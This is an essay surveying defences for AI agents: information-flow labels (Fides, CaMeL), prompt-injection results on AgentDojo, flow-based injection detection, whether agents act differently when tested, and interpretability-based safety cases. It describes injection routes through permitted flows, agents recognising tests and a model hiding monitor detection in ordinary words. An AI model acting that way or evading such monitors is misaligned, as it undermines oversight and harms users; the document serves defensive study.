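*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes Fides, a system built at Microsoft. Each piece of data has a label that records whether it is trusted and who may read it. Anything derived from several pieces is untrusted if any of them was, and only people who may read all of them may read the result. If Ann, Bob and Carol may read one file, and Bob, Carol and Dan may read another, only Bob and Carol may read a summary of both. A model's reply gets the combined label of everything the model was given, because Fides cannot determine which parts the model used.

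Fides checks these labels before it runs a tool. It has two basic policies:

- A consequential action, such as a payment, may go ahead only if no untrusted data influenced it.
- A tool may send information out only if every recipient is allowed to read it.

With these policies alone, an agent could do very little after reading its first email. Fides therefore keeps untrusted text out of the main model's conversation by storing it in a variable and showing the model only the variable's name. Suppose a user asks the agent to summarize three emails and send the summary to a colleague.

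| Step | Labels only | Fides |
|---|---|---|
| Read the emails | The text enters the conversation, which becomes untrusted | The text goes into variable A, and the conversation stays trusted |
| Summarise them | The main model writes an untrusted summary | A separate model with no tools summarises A into variable B |
| Send the summary | Blocked, because untrusted text influenced the decision to send | Allowed, because only the contents of B are untrusted |

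Some tasks require the main model to use information from the emails, such as whether one of them asks for a meeting. The separate model can then be restricted to answering yes or no. A policy may allow the main model to receive this single bit from an untrusted source because it is too small to contain an injected instruction.

For confidentiality, Costa and colleagues prove explicit secrecy. A fixed sequence of the agent's steps has some effect g on stored data. If two sets of data d₁ and d₂ have the same public part, then g(d₁) and g(d₂) must also have the same public part. This rules out explicit flows but not implicit ones. For example, an agent that emails the cleaner only when the diamond is away reveals where the diamond is, even if the email is blank.

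Noninterference would rule out both. Costa and colleagues consider it too restrictive, because it would essentially stop an agent from using any tool that writes public data after using one that reads secrets. Garby and colleagues doubt that explicit secrecy is very useful in languages where programs can pass code as data, because implicit flows can then leak information very efficiently.

The proof ignores clues such as timing and assumes that the model is deterministic. Fides also assumes that the user's request, the system's instructions and the tool descriptions are trustworthy.

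### Attacks stopped and tasks lost

AgentDojo is a set of 97 simulated office, travel, banking and messaging tasks, with 36 goals that an attacker tries to achieve by planting text in the data. Costa and colleagues ran it with OpenAI's GPT-4o. The table gives the number of successful attacks and the percentage of tasks completed when there was no attack.

| Agent | Successful attacks | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack messaging |
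|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, no policy checks | 152 | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Basic, with checks | 0 | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| Fides, no checks | 21 | 63.5 | 50.0 | 65.0 | 63.8 |
| Fides, with checks | 0 | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

The attack counts exclude cases that the researchers judged harmless or wrongly scored, including three against Fides with checks. Averaged over the four areas, the unprotected agent completed 84 percent of tasks and Fides with checks completed 50 percent. The basic agent with checks completed 42 percent, so hiding text in variables recovered only some of the tasks lost to the checks.

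A better model can reduce the loss. GPT-4o sometimes confused the names of variables, and switching to o1, a reasoning model, raised Fides with checks from 41 to 68 percent on travel tasks. Other failures occur because the policy works as intended. Several banking tasks tell the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the policy forbids when the file is untrusted. Over 40 percent of banking and messaging tasks require the agent to choose its actions based on what it reads.

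The zeros also depend on how the researchers chose the labels. They marked a type of data as untrusted if at least one AgentDojo attack used it. This fairly tests whether the policies work when the labels are right, but a company labelling its own data would not know in advance which types of data attackers will use.

### Writing the plan before reading the data

In CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, one model sets the agent's plan by writing a Python program to carry out the user's request. This model receives only the request and descriptions of the tools. A second model, which has no tools, processes untrusted text when the program calls for it. The software that runs the program tracks each value's origin and checks policies before each tool call.

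In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) call the resulting guarantee control-flow integrity. The agent's tool calls must follow a plan that depends only on trusted information. Untrusted data can determine which of the plan's branches the program takes, but it can't add a branch. This guarantee is weaker than noninterference, which would also prevent untrusted data from selecting a branch that led to a different trusted action. An attacker can still corrupt the values that pass through a legitimate plan, so CaMeL also needs policies.

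According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), CaMeL stops nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo and completes a comparable share of the tasks. Peters-Gill and colleagues extended AgentDojo to teams of agents that delegate work to one another. Attacks succeeded 12.9 percent of the time without CaMeL and 0.2 percent of the time when every agent used CaMeL with no policies switched on. As with ordinary programs, a guarantee for each part does not automatically hold for the whole system.

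### A theorem for programs that call models

CaMeL was published without a formal proof. Garby and colleagues provide one for similarly built agents. They use the LLMbda calculus, a small programming language whose programs can prompt a model and run the code it returns. The conversation with the model also has a label, and a program can start a fresh conversation to keep untrusted text out of later prompts.

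Two programs e₀ and e₁ are related, written e₀ ~ₖ e₁, if they differ only in data that an observer at level k is not allowed to depend on. The theorem is that if e₀ ~ₖ e₁ and both programs finish, their results and conversations are also related by ~ₖ. This property, called termination-insensitive noninterference, covers both secrecy and integrity.

The theorem needs a restriction because policies have to inspect labels. A tool that refuses untrusted text must ask whether the text is untrusted, and the answer can itself reveal something. Suppose there are three levels, public, internal and secret. Two values are both marked internal on the outside, but one has a secret inside. They should look the same to a member of the public. Yet the test "is this at most internal?" gives yes for one and no for the other, and the answer is public. Garby and colleagues prove the theorem for programs that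 meet any one of these conditions:

- The program never tests labels.
- It uses only one label besides the lowest.
- It tests labels only in ways that stop the program on failure, or that give the answer itself a high enough label.

Their proof assumes a deterministic model and also treats all data as part of the program from the start, whereas real agents fetch data as they run. They modelled CaMeL's pattern in one example rather than the whole system, and left the AgentDojo benchmark for future work, so nobody knows how many tasks an agent could no longer complete if it met the theorem's conditions.

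### Harm through permitted flows

In Garby and colleagues' example, a user asks an agent to find the sender's address in the latest email and send that person a reminder about a meeting. The email contains an instruction to send a cancellation instead. An ordinary agent follows it. The protected agent sends the reminder, and the theorem guarantees that no change to the email could alter its subject or body. But the recipient's address comes from the email, so the policy must let it depend on untrusted text. An attacker who could make the separate model extract a different address would redirect the reminder without violating the policy.

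Fides has similar gaps. An email can instruct the separate model to write an empty summary, and the agent will send it. Approved releases can do more damage, because restricting their size limits how much information gets through but not how much harm it can do. One bit is too small to contain an injected instruction, but if it answers the question "Is this visitor authorised?", a yes is enough to let a thief in.

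Labels can also be wrong. One AgentDojo task asks the agent to change the user's password if it finds a suspicious transaction. Fides hid the transaction's description, which was untrusted, but showed the model the amount, which was labelled trusted. The model found the amount suspicious and changed the password, which the policy allowed. If a stranger could choose that amount by sending the user money, the stranger could trigger a password change and the labels would record no untrusted influence. Costa and colleagues mention that a system might relabel a document as trusted after a classifier finds no injection in it. The guarantee would then depend on the classifier's accuracy.

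### Flow through the model

These systems assume that a model's output may depend on all of its input. The assumption is safe because each position in a standard language model can draw on every earlier position, so the whole conversation can affect the next token. Label creep is gradual in ordinary programs, but here the output takes on the labels of all the input after a single call.

In *GIF*, Štorek, Holzer and colleagues (2026) try to measure how much of the dependence is real. Their method, Geometric Information Flow, starts with one span of the input, such as a sentence in an email, and the vectors that represent its tokens in the model. Suppose we add random noise U with variance τ to those vectors, leave the rest of the input alone and observe the next token, Y. The information flow is the mutual information I(U; Y), which measures how much information Y gives about U.

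Nobody can calculate this exactly for a large model, so Štorek and colleagues approximate the model near the given input. The Jacobian J is a table of how fast each number in the model's final state changes as each number in the span's vectors changes. A matrix W turns the final state into a score for every possible token, and another matrix F measures how much a change in scores alters the tokens' probabilities. Together they give

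M = (WJ)ᵀ F (WJ), GIF = ½ log det(I + τM),

where I in the second formula is the identity matrix. The theorem is that

I(U; Y) ≤ GIF + o(τ),

where o(τ) is an error that shrinks faster than τ as the noise gets smaller.

In the simplest case, the span is a single number and there are two equally likely tokens. If raising the number by 1 changes the difference between the tokens' scores by s, then M = s²/4. With τ = 0.01, a span with s = 4 has a flow of 0.028 bits and a span with s = 0.4 has a flow of 0.0003 bits. A tenth of the effect on the scores therefore gives about a hundredth of the flow.

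Štorek and colleagues checked the proof with Lean 4, a program that verifies every step of a mathematical argument. They point out that this certifies the mathematics under its assumptions, not any deployed model. The main assumption is that near the given input, the error from treating the model as linear grows no faster than the square of the change in the input. The theorem doesn't specify how small the noise has to be.

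The restriction to small changes seriously limits the method's use for safety claims. Suppose the vault's lock opens when a neuron's output is positive, and the neuron outputs z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. An ordinary badge gives z = −5, and a badge with a secret phrase gives z = 5. Small changes to the ordinary badge leave the output at 0, so the Jacobian and the measured flow are both zero. Yet replacing the ordinary badge with the one containing the secret phrase opens the vault. Noninterference covers every possible badge, whereas this method covers only badges very close to the one being scanned.

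### Finding attacks by their flow

The method may still be useful for detecting runs that break the rules. Štorek and colleagues ranked the input tokens by their flow into each tool call, then counted how many of the top 50 belonged to an injected instruction or a piece of private data. The count detected these runs with an average AUROC across six open-weight models of 0.91 on AgentDojo, 0.92 on another test of injection and 0.75 on a test of privacy leaks. Ranking tokens by the model's attention scores instead gave 0.84, 0.76 and 0.57 on the same tests.

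The researchers describe the method's recall, the share of violations it catches, as near-perfect. AUROC doesn't give a rate of false alarms because it isn't tied to a single threshold. Precision, the share of alarms that are correct, gives some indication of how common they are. Averaged over different levels of recall, precision was about 0.70 on AgentDojo, 0.93 on the other injection test and 0.44 on the privacy test, where more than half the alarms would typically be false. Some false alarms may be genuine flows that the benchmark doesn't count. In one AgentDojo run, an agent sent an email to the attacker's address but with the wrong contents. The attack was scored as a failure, although 31 percent of the flow into the address came from the injected text.

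These scores rely on knowing which tokens are the attack, which a defender wouldn't know. In a more realistic test, the researchers highlighted up to three spans with the highest flow and asked a language model whether to allow the action. This worked about as well as having the same model read the whole record, or somewhat better, and usually at much lower cost. But the theorem doesn't cover the language model's decision.

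### "The action does not depend on whether the run is a test"

Developers would like a similar guarantee about tests. If an agent's actions were the same whether or not it was being tested, good behaviour in tests would be evidence about real use. This can be written in the same form as noninterference. Let R be a set of matched pairs (x, x′), where x is the full input in a test and x′ is the same situation in real use. The claim is that for every pair in R and every action a,

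Pr[a | x] = Pr[a | x′].

Each test has to be compared with its matching real situation. Suppose an agent lies in 50 of 1,000 tests and in 50 of the 1,000 matching real situations. The rates are equal, but if no pair contains two lies, then in 100 pairs the difference between test and reality changed whether the agent lied.

The harder problem is choosing R. For the badge claim, a pair is any two inputs that differ only on the scanner's wire, but no single part of an agent's input marks it as a test. Suppose the vault's owners test an agent with an email in which a guard asks it to open the back door at 3 a.m. The agent might notice that the guard has a very common name, that the mailbox holds only four messages, or that the temptation looks contrived. To make a realistic version, the owners could use a real guard's name, but the agent may have good reason to trust that guard. They could fill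 the mailbox with real messages, but one of those might bear on the request. Each edit that removes a cue may also change the right action.

If the owners edit too little, both versions look like tests, so an agent that behaves well only in tests would treat them alike and pass. If they edit too much, an agent may fail for responding sensibly to a real difference. Somebody has to decide which differences should affect the agent's behaviour. That decision is an especially difficult input-output label because it applies to a pair of whole situations instead of a single input. Erasing test information from the network's activations would require the same judgement.

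Editing one cue at a time doesn't avoid the problem. If x₁ matches x₂ and x₂ matches x₃, the claim requires the same behaviour in x₁ and x₃. A long enough series of harmless-looking edits could therefore connect two situations that call for different actions. Letting the probability of any action differ by up to ε at each step helps a little, but the permitted difference can grow to kε over k steps.

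Label tracking can't isolate the cues that reveal a test if they may appear anywhere in the input, because every part of the input, and therefore every action, then needs the label "may reveal a test". Some cues can be separated from the rest of the input, such as the computer's name, the clock or the account number. Developers could hide these in variables, as Fides hides emails, and prove that the agent's choice of action doesn't depend on them. The agent might still recognise the test from the text of the request.

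Developers can also replay the exact input from a real case. The two inputs are then identical, so no agent can treat them differently, and nobody has to judge whether they match. But this covers only the first action. Once the agent does something that didn't happen in the real case, the developers have to invent what happens next, and what they invent may contain cues.

Even a proven claim would not rule out harm. An agent that opens the door to anyone who asks politely could satisfy the claim, because it does so in tests and in real use alike. Tests would reveal this behavior only if they included a polite request, which the claim doesn't ensure. The owners may also want an exception that lets a guard tell the agent that a burglary is a drill, so it need not call the police. This is an approved release of information about whether the run is a test, but a thief could send the same message.

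## Whether these claims need labels for internal states after all

The claim that badge text cannot change a lock command refers only to badges and locks. Other mechanism-level claims use words such as "result", "score" and "reason", which seem to describe what something inside the network stands for. If these claims can't be made without such words, they may be as indeterminate as the claims about goals they were supposed to replace.

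### Four arguments for labels

Any two runs of a network on different inputs differ in some activation, so a claim that both used the same mechanism needs a rule about which differences to ignore. An obvious rule is to ignore differences that don't affect what the network represents. Approximate matches between a network and an algorithm raise the same problem. Geiger and colleagues imagine a network that matches the equality algorithm except on one unequal pair of inputs. That pair puts the network into the state that equal pairs produce, so the network gives the wrong answer. An algorithm with that exception written in would match perfectly. If the simpler algorithm is the right description, the network has misrepresented the pair, but under the other description it has made no mistake. Geiger and colleagues suggest preferring the simpler algorithm because it may predict more, so a rule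 about which differences to ignore need not mention what the network represents.

Another argument for labels is that some worrying computations are defined by what their internal states represent. For example, the purely structural definition of search also covered a filter for camera images, because it didn't require any state to be a prediction.

The linking premise seems to need labels too. The owners fear a network that compares predicted footage. Without the words "compares predicted footage", they could describe the network only in terms of branches and numbers, and would have no obvious reason to fear it.

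Chalmers (2025) makes the most general argument in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*. He thinks understanding an AI system requires identifying its propositional attitudes, which are states such as believing or wanting something to be the case. Knowing which concepts are active is not enough, because "kill" and "humans" could both be active in a system that represents "Don't kill humans". Knowing the whole proposition is not enough either, because a lending system might believe that banks often refuse loans to some group, or have that as a goal. Chalmers proposes "thought logging", in which another system would use the algorithmic facts about an AI, and perhaps facts about its surroundings, to list the AI's attitudes over time. He allows for generalised attitudes that don't require a mind, so even a thermostat can have a goal in this sense.

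Chalmers considers the objection that algorithmic facts could predict everything an AI does. He replies that people might not be able to follow such an explanation, that it would not tell them why the system acted, and that it might miss generalisations. But he accepts that several explanations of the same system can be useful, and says that an algorithmic one will often predict better. That concession matters because a safety claim needs to support predictions whether or not it gives the system's reasons. His point about generalisations is harder to answer. The vault's owners care about inputs that nobody has tried, and "it wants to keep the diamond safe" would be a compact way to predict what the system does on them, if it were true.

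There may be no fact about whether a log of a system's attitudes is true. *Can we propositionally interpret AI Agents?* (2026) points out that, on interpretivist theories, a system's attitudes are whatever best makes sense of its behaviour and internal organisation, and several incompatible sets of attitudes may fit equally well. One log of the vault network could list the goal "the diamond stays in the vault", and an equally good log could list "the cameras show a diamond". Chalmers doesn't have to accept interpretivism, since he also describes theories that combine how a system uses a state with what information the state carries, but he says that use alone often leaves indeterminacies. His argument is a good reason to want a log of attitudes, but it doesn't establish that the log would be determinate enough for a safety claim.

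### Re-encoding the network's states

Renaming a state changes nothing in the network. Some claims survive a more drastic change, in which engineers alter the states themselves. Suppose one part of a network computes a state h, and the rest computes the output g(h). The engineers replace h with φ(h), where φ is any reversible function, and make the rest of the network undo the change before it continues. For every input, the output is

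g(φ⁻¹(φ(h))) = g(h),

which is the same as before. The probability of a catastrophic output depends only on the function from inputs to outputs, so it stays the same. So does noninterference between badges and locks, and so does the depth of the shallowest circuit under a given size limit. No decision about what h stands for could make these claims true or false.

Claims about what a decoder can extract are less stable. Suppose again that an activation x averages 0 both on ordinary nights and during tests, but its standard deviation is 1 on ordinary nights and 3 during tests. A linear probe fitted with a convex loss can't detect tests from x. If the state is the pair (x, 0), the reversible function φ(a, b) = (a, b + a²) turns it into (x, x²). The second number averages 1 on ordinary nights and 9 during tests, so a linear probe can now detect tests, although the network's outputs are the same.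 The result depends on the encoding, but we can calculate it without saying what x represents.

The measures that stay the same under every re-encoding do so because they ignore how the network computes its outputs. They can't distinguish a network that searches from a lookup table with the same outputs. To distinguish the two, engineers have to choose which maps to allow. They can choose by convention, but they then need to explain why the convention identifies the dangerous computations, and the natural way to do that is to refer to what the states represent.

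### Labels that people already share

When an agent uses a tool to send an email, people can identify the action without looking inside the network, because software carries out the request and the message either reaches the recipient or doesn't. The words in the message also have public meanings. Chalmers mentions a theory on which "+" means addition because of how a community uses it.

Appealing to public use doesn't answer Kripke's sceptic, who can ask what in a community's past additions rules out its having meant quus. But the owners don't need an answer, because if they disagree about whether a laboratory-grown diamond counts as a diamond, they can adopt a rule and relabel the examples. If they adopted a rule about what to call the network's goal, they still wouldn't know from it what the network will do.

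A word's public meaning may also be a poor guide to how a model uses it. A model could learn to write "however" in its reasoning whenever it detected a monitor. Readers would still understand the word, but they would not know that, for the model, it also signalled a monitor. Public use helps even less with pairs of test and real situations, because no shared practice determines which cues should affect an agent's behaviour.

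### Training history

Another proposal is to work out what a state means from how it arose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* describes theories in which a state's content depends on its function, and function usually depends on past selection. In an early definition by the philosopher Larry Wright, a thing's function is an effect it has that explains why it is there. For example, a heart's function is to pump blood because pumping blood explains why animals have hearts. In some teleological theories, learning can take the place of evolution.

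Cappelen and Dever make a similar point about SmartCredit. With different training data, the same initial network could have learned to assess people's politics or favourite films, so its history helps to explain why its output is about credit. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) treats training as artificial selection that gives functions to a model's weights. It acknowledges that mutations are random, whereas training adjusts weights in the direction that lowers the error. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) draws on the philosopher Nicholas Shea, who says learning from feedback is one of the processes that can determine what counts as success for a system. If these theories are right, engineers might be able to infer a state's content from the training record.

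A standard objection to basing content on history is Swampman, an exact physical copy of a person that comes into existence by chance. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) explains that Swampman has the right internal organisation but not the history that is supposed to give it content. Shea accepts that a newly created Swampman would not yet have settled content. The equivalent for the vault would be a file of random numbers that happened to match the network's weights. A network with those weights would behave exactly like the original, including during tests, yet "this network does not represent tests" would be true of it. This will never happen in practice, but it shows that a claim based on historical content can be true of one network and false of another that behaves identically.

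*Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024) says it is arguably hard to find a function directed at the world in the first stage of training, when a language model learns to predict text. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) considers whether later training on human feedback could supply one. If raters reward a model for describing the world accurately, some of its internal states may acquire the function of tracking the world. A state's content would then depend partly on what the raters checked.

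The most serious objection for the vault is that a state's history may not settle what the state is about. A toad has a state that responds to flies, and this state helped its ancestors to eat. It could be about flies, small dark moving things or food, since these usually came together. *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* reports that this problem was a leading reason for the idea that the whole approach might be doomed. The diamond and its image also always came together in the vault's training cases, so either one explains equally well why training kept a state that responded to both. The training history could separate them if inspectors had opened the vault and penalised the network for missing a fake, but then the training cases would already have distinguished the two goals.

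*The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) adds that history can give a state content only if other parts of the system already use that state in an organised way. Someone therefore has to identify the state and the parts that use it before consulting the history, which again requires choosing among maps.

Training history is more useful when engineers treat it as a record of origins and don't try to derive meanings from it. They can record that certain documents changed only certain weights, or that a mechanism was active on the trusted set. Those facts remain true whatever the network's states are about.

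### Labels as a gloss

Egan views everyday content as a gloss on a computational theory, not as part of it. Engineers could treat internal labels in the same way. They could use a label such as "deception" to choose which feature to investigate, then use a test that doesn't depend on the label to decide whether to rely on it.

But Shagrir's objection to Egan suggests that the choice of mathematical function may be a gloss too. If so, "runs a search" might be a gloss, and denying that a network runs a search would only reject one way of describing it. Engineers could instead deny that the network has a specified causal pattern, but they would still have to explain why that pattern is dangerous.

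Labels can also affect the result. If engineers use them to choose which features to monitor, they may never test a dangerous feature that has a harmless-sounding label. Labels can also be vague. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) repeats a warning from Chalmers that talk of "features" obscures the difference between kinds of content. For example, a feature labelled "diamond" might represent diamonds in general or the proposition that a diamond is present.

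### One feature with two readings

Suppose the vault network has a feature, F, that was active in training exactly when a diamond was in the vault and on camera. One researcher labels it "diamond in the vault" and another labels it "diamond on camera". They then replace the diamond with a convincing fake, and F stays active. The first researcher says F has misrepresented the vault, while the second says it has correctly represented the picture.

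The principles Chalmers describes might not settle the matter. F carries information about the picture even when the stone is fake, which supports the camera reading. But F may also cause the network to bolt the vault door and leave the cameras unprotected, which suggests the network uses F to guard the diamond.

The two researchers agree on some claims because F does not appear in them. They calculate the same opaque depth and the same probability of a catastrophic output, and they agree about whether badge text can affect the locks.

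Suppose the network predicts F's future value under several commands and chooses the command with the highest prediction. Both researchers agree that it searches over a later outcome, but the claim that it does not compare predicted footage is false if F is read as the camera and true if F is read as the vault. They can avoid this disagreement by asking whether the predicted values match later footage under an agreed map.

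The researchers may also disagree about whether the fake is an anomaly. It is an anomaly if the trusted mechanism is "F is active because the diamond is in the vault", but normal if the mechanism is "F is active because a diamond is on camera". This is another version of the problem of how finely to divide reasons. A numerical score, such as the one based on small changes to the weights, is the same for both researchers.

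The claim "the network does not represent whether the diamond is in the vault" could be true on the camera reading but is false on the vault reading. If the claim is instead that no allowed decoder can distinguish real diamonds from fakes in a set of labelled examples, the researchers will agree on the result.

The verdict therefore depends on the reading only when the claim uses F's label. That label is open in the same way as the network's goal, since the candidates and the evidence are the same. A goal raises the additional question of whether the network is trying to bring about what F represents or merely registering it. However, Bergman argues that some representations may be indeterminate, much as some words are vague, and that propositional attitudes need not be indeterminate as a result. If he is right, replacing goals with labelled features could make safety claims less determinate.

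Labels on examples are usually much safer than labels for internal states, because an inspector can test the stone but could not tell by any inspection whether F is about the stone or its picture.

### From mechanism to harm

Let K be the computation that a safety claim excludes, and let H be the harm that the owners want to prevent. Harm happens either with K or without it, so

Pr[H] ≤ Pr[K] + Pr[H | no K].

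The mechanism-level claim limits the first term, and the linking premise has to limit the second. Suppose K occurs on at most one reading in 100,000, but harm occurs without K on one reading in 1,000. Harm then occurs on at most 101 readings in 100,000, and making K a hundred times rarer would hardly change that limit.

The network could cause harm without search by imitating people. Suppose it learned from the logs of human guards who propped the back door open at four o'clock for deliveries. It might open the door every afternoon without comparing any outcomes. The claim that it doesn't search would be true, but the diamond would still be at risk.

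The network might instead search harmlessly, by comparing patrol routes and choosing the one that covers the building best. Excluding all search would then lead the owners to reject a useful network, but it would not make the safety argument fail.

The mechanism-level claim and the harm must also cover the same system and the same period. A system can search across many calls even if no single forward pass does, as the graph-searching network showed. Small probabilities accumulate as well. At one reading a second, the network processes 86,400 readings a day. If K has a probability of one in 100,000 on each reading and the readings are independent, the chance that it occurs at least once in a day is

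1 − (1 − 10⁻⁵)^86,400 ≈ 0.58.

The table compares what each kind of claim requires.

| Claim | Internal labels | Input-output labels | Linking premise |
|---|---|---|---|
| No search over distant outcomes | "Option", "result" and "score", unless a match with later inputs replaces them | Which inputs show the outcome | Serious harm requires comparing distant outcomes |
| Low opaque serial depth | None | Which intermediate text is readable | Harmful plans need many hidden steps, and people will notice the visible ones |
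| Low probability of a catastrophic output | None | Which outputs are catastrophic | The definition covers the serious harms, and the tested inputs resemble real ones |
| No new mechanism | None for a numerical score, but needed if people sort reasons by meaning | Which cases belong in the trusted set | Mechanisms that were safe on trusted cases remain safe |
| No usable information about a subject | None for a decoder test, but needed for "represents" | Which examples concern the subject | Harm requires that information, and the system can't get it elsewhere |
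| Noninterference | None | Which inputs must not affect which outputs | Harm would have to come through a forbidden flow |

A safety claim that avoids labels for internal states doesn't always need a stronger premise to link it to harm. Neither an estimate of catastrophic outputs nor a limit on depth needs such labels. The estimate can rely on a modest premise because the definition of a catastrophic output already describes the harm, while the limit on depth needs a substantial premise about how much hidden computation a harmful plan requires.

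### Testing the premise without attributing goals

To test the premise, the owners could take networks that show no sign of search, run them in a simulated vault and count how often the diamond disappears. This would estimate Pr[H | no K] without attributing goals to the networks. Rajcic and Søgaard recommend observing AI systems in realistic simulations, and say that this doesn't require attributing mental states.

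The result may not carry over to the real vault. Rajcic and Søgaard use Emily Sullivan's term "link uncertainty" for this kind of doubt. They think it is high in studies where people read a model's reasoning and judge whether it would cause harm, because those studies don't measure effects on users. They also acknowledge that the ways people use AI keep changing, so a realistic simulation can become outdated. If the network recognised the simulation, the estimate could be misleading from the start.

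Anthropic has published sketches of safety cases for highly capable models. A safety case is an argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular environment. In one sketch, the developer finds features associated with concepts such as deception and malign plans, then ends any session in which a highly concerning feature becomes active. The sketch relies on the premise that highly concerning reasoning always activates at least one of these features. It does not assume that the features are real components of the model's thinking.

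The developer would test this premise on three model organisms, which are models deliberately made to misbehave. In the hypothetical results, some of the chosen features are active every time a model organism misbehaves and inactive in situations that seem benign. Switching them off also prevents the harmful behaviour. These tests could succeed even if the feature labelled "deception" represented something else. The label would therefore help developers find the feature, but it wouldn't be part of the evidence.

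In a forum post, Goldowsky-Dill asks how the developer would find the features of high concern. Under the sketch, the developer withdraws the model if these features activate more than a handful of times, so they must almost never be active in ordinary use. But automatic methods for labelling features currently need examples of them being active. The sketch suggests instructing the model to misbehave, or altering its activations, and looking for features that respond. This would provide examples, but a model that misbehaves without being instructed to might use other features.

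Three successful tests would also be weak evidence. A monitor that misses a share p of harmful models would catch three randomly chosen ones with probability (1 − p)³, which is 12.5 percent when p is 0.5. At 95 percent confidence, three successes would rule out only miss rates above 63 percent, and lowering that limit to 5 percent would take 59 successes without a failure. Model organisms are not a random sample either. The sketch requires them to represent "the most plausible forms of malign AI", and it is hard to judge plausibility without considering what such an AI might want.

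Developers could avoid that judgement by choosing training methods instead of goals. They could train many models with realistic variations in data and rewards, then test the monitor on every model that caused harm in simulation. The evidence would then not depend on claims about goals, but the sample would leave out any model that caused harm only in real use.

Another part of the sketch relies more heavily on an internal label. The developer alters a feature related to truth so that the model acts as if it is sure it is being tested, or sure it is not. The developer then compares the model's behaviour in the two cases. Finding no difference is reassuring only if the alteration would have changed the behaviour of a model that treats tests differently. The developer could check this on models trained to treat tests differently, without settling whether the feature represents truth.

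Anthropic says none of its sketches fully succeeds. As a pilot exercise, it later released a report that was meant to be roughly a complete case about misalignment risks from its existing systems. It said at the time it knew of no similar document from another leading developer.

A safety case for the vault could combine several claims so that each covers harms that another misses. Noninterference would cover orders written on badges, while an estimate of catastrophic outputs could cover the habit of opening the back door, if the definition of a catastrophic output included it. The owners could add up the limits for each kind of harm, but the total would need an allowance for harms nobody had listed.
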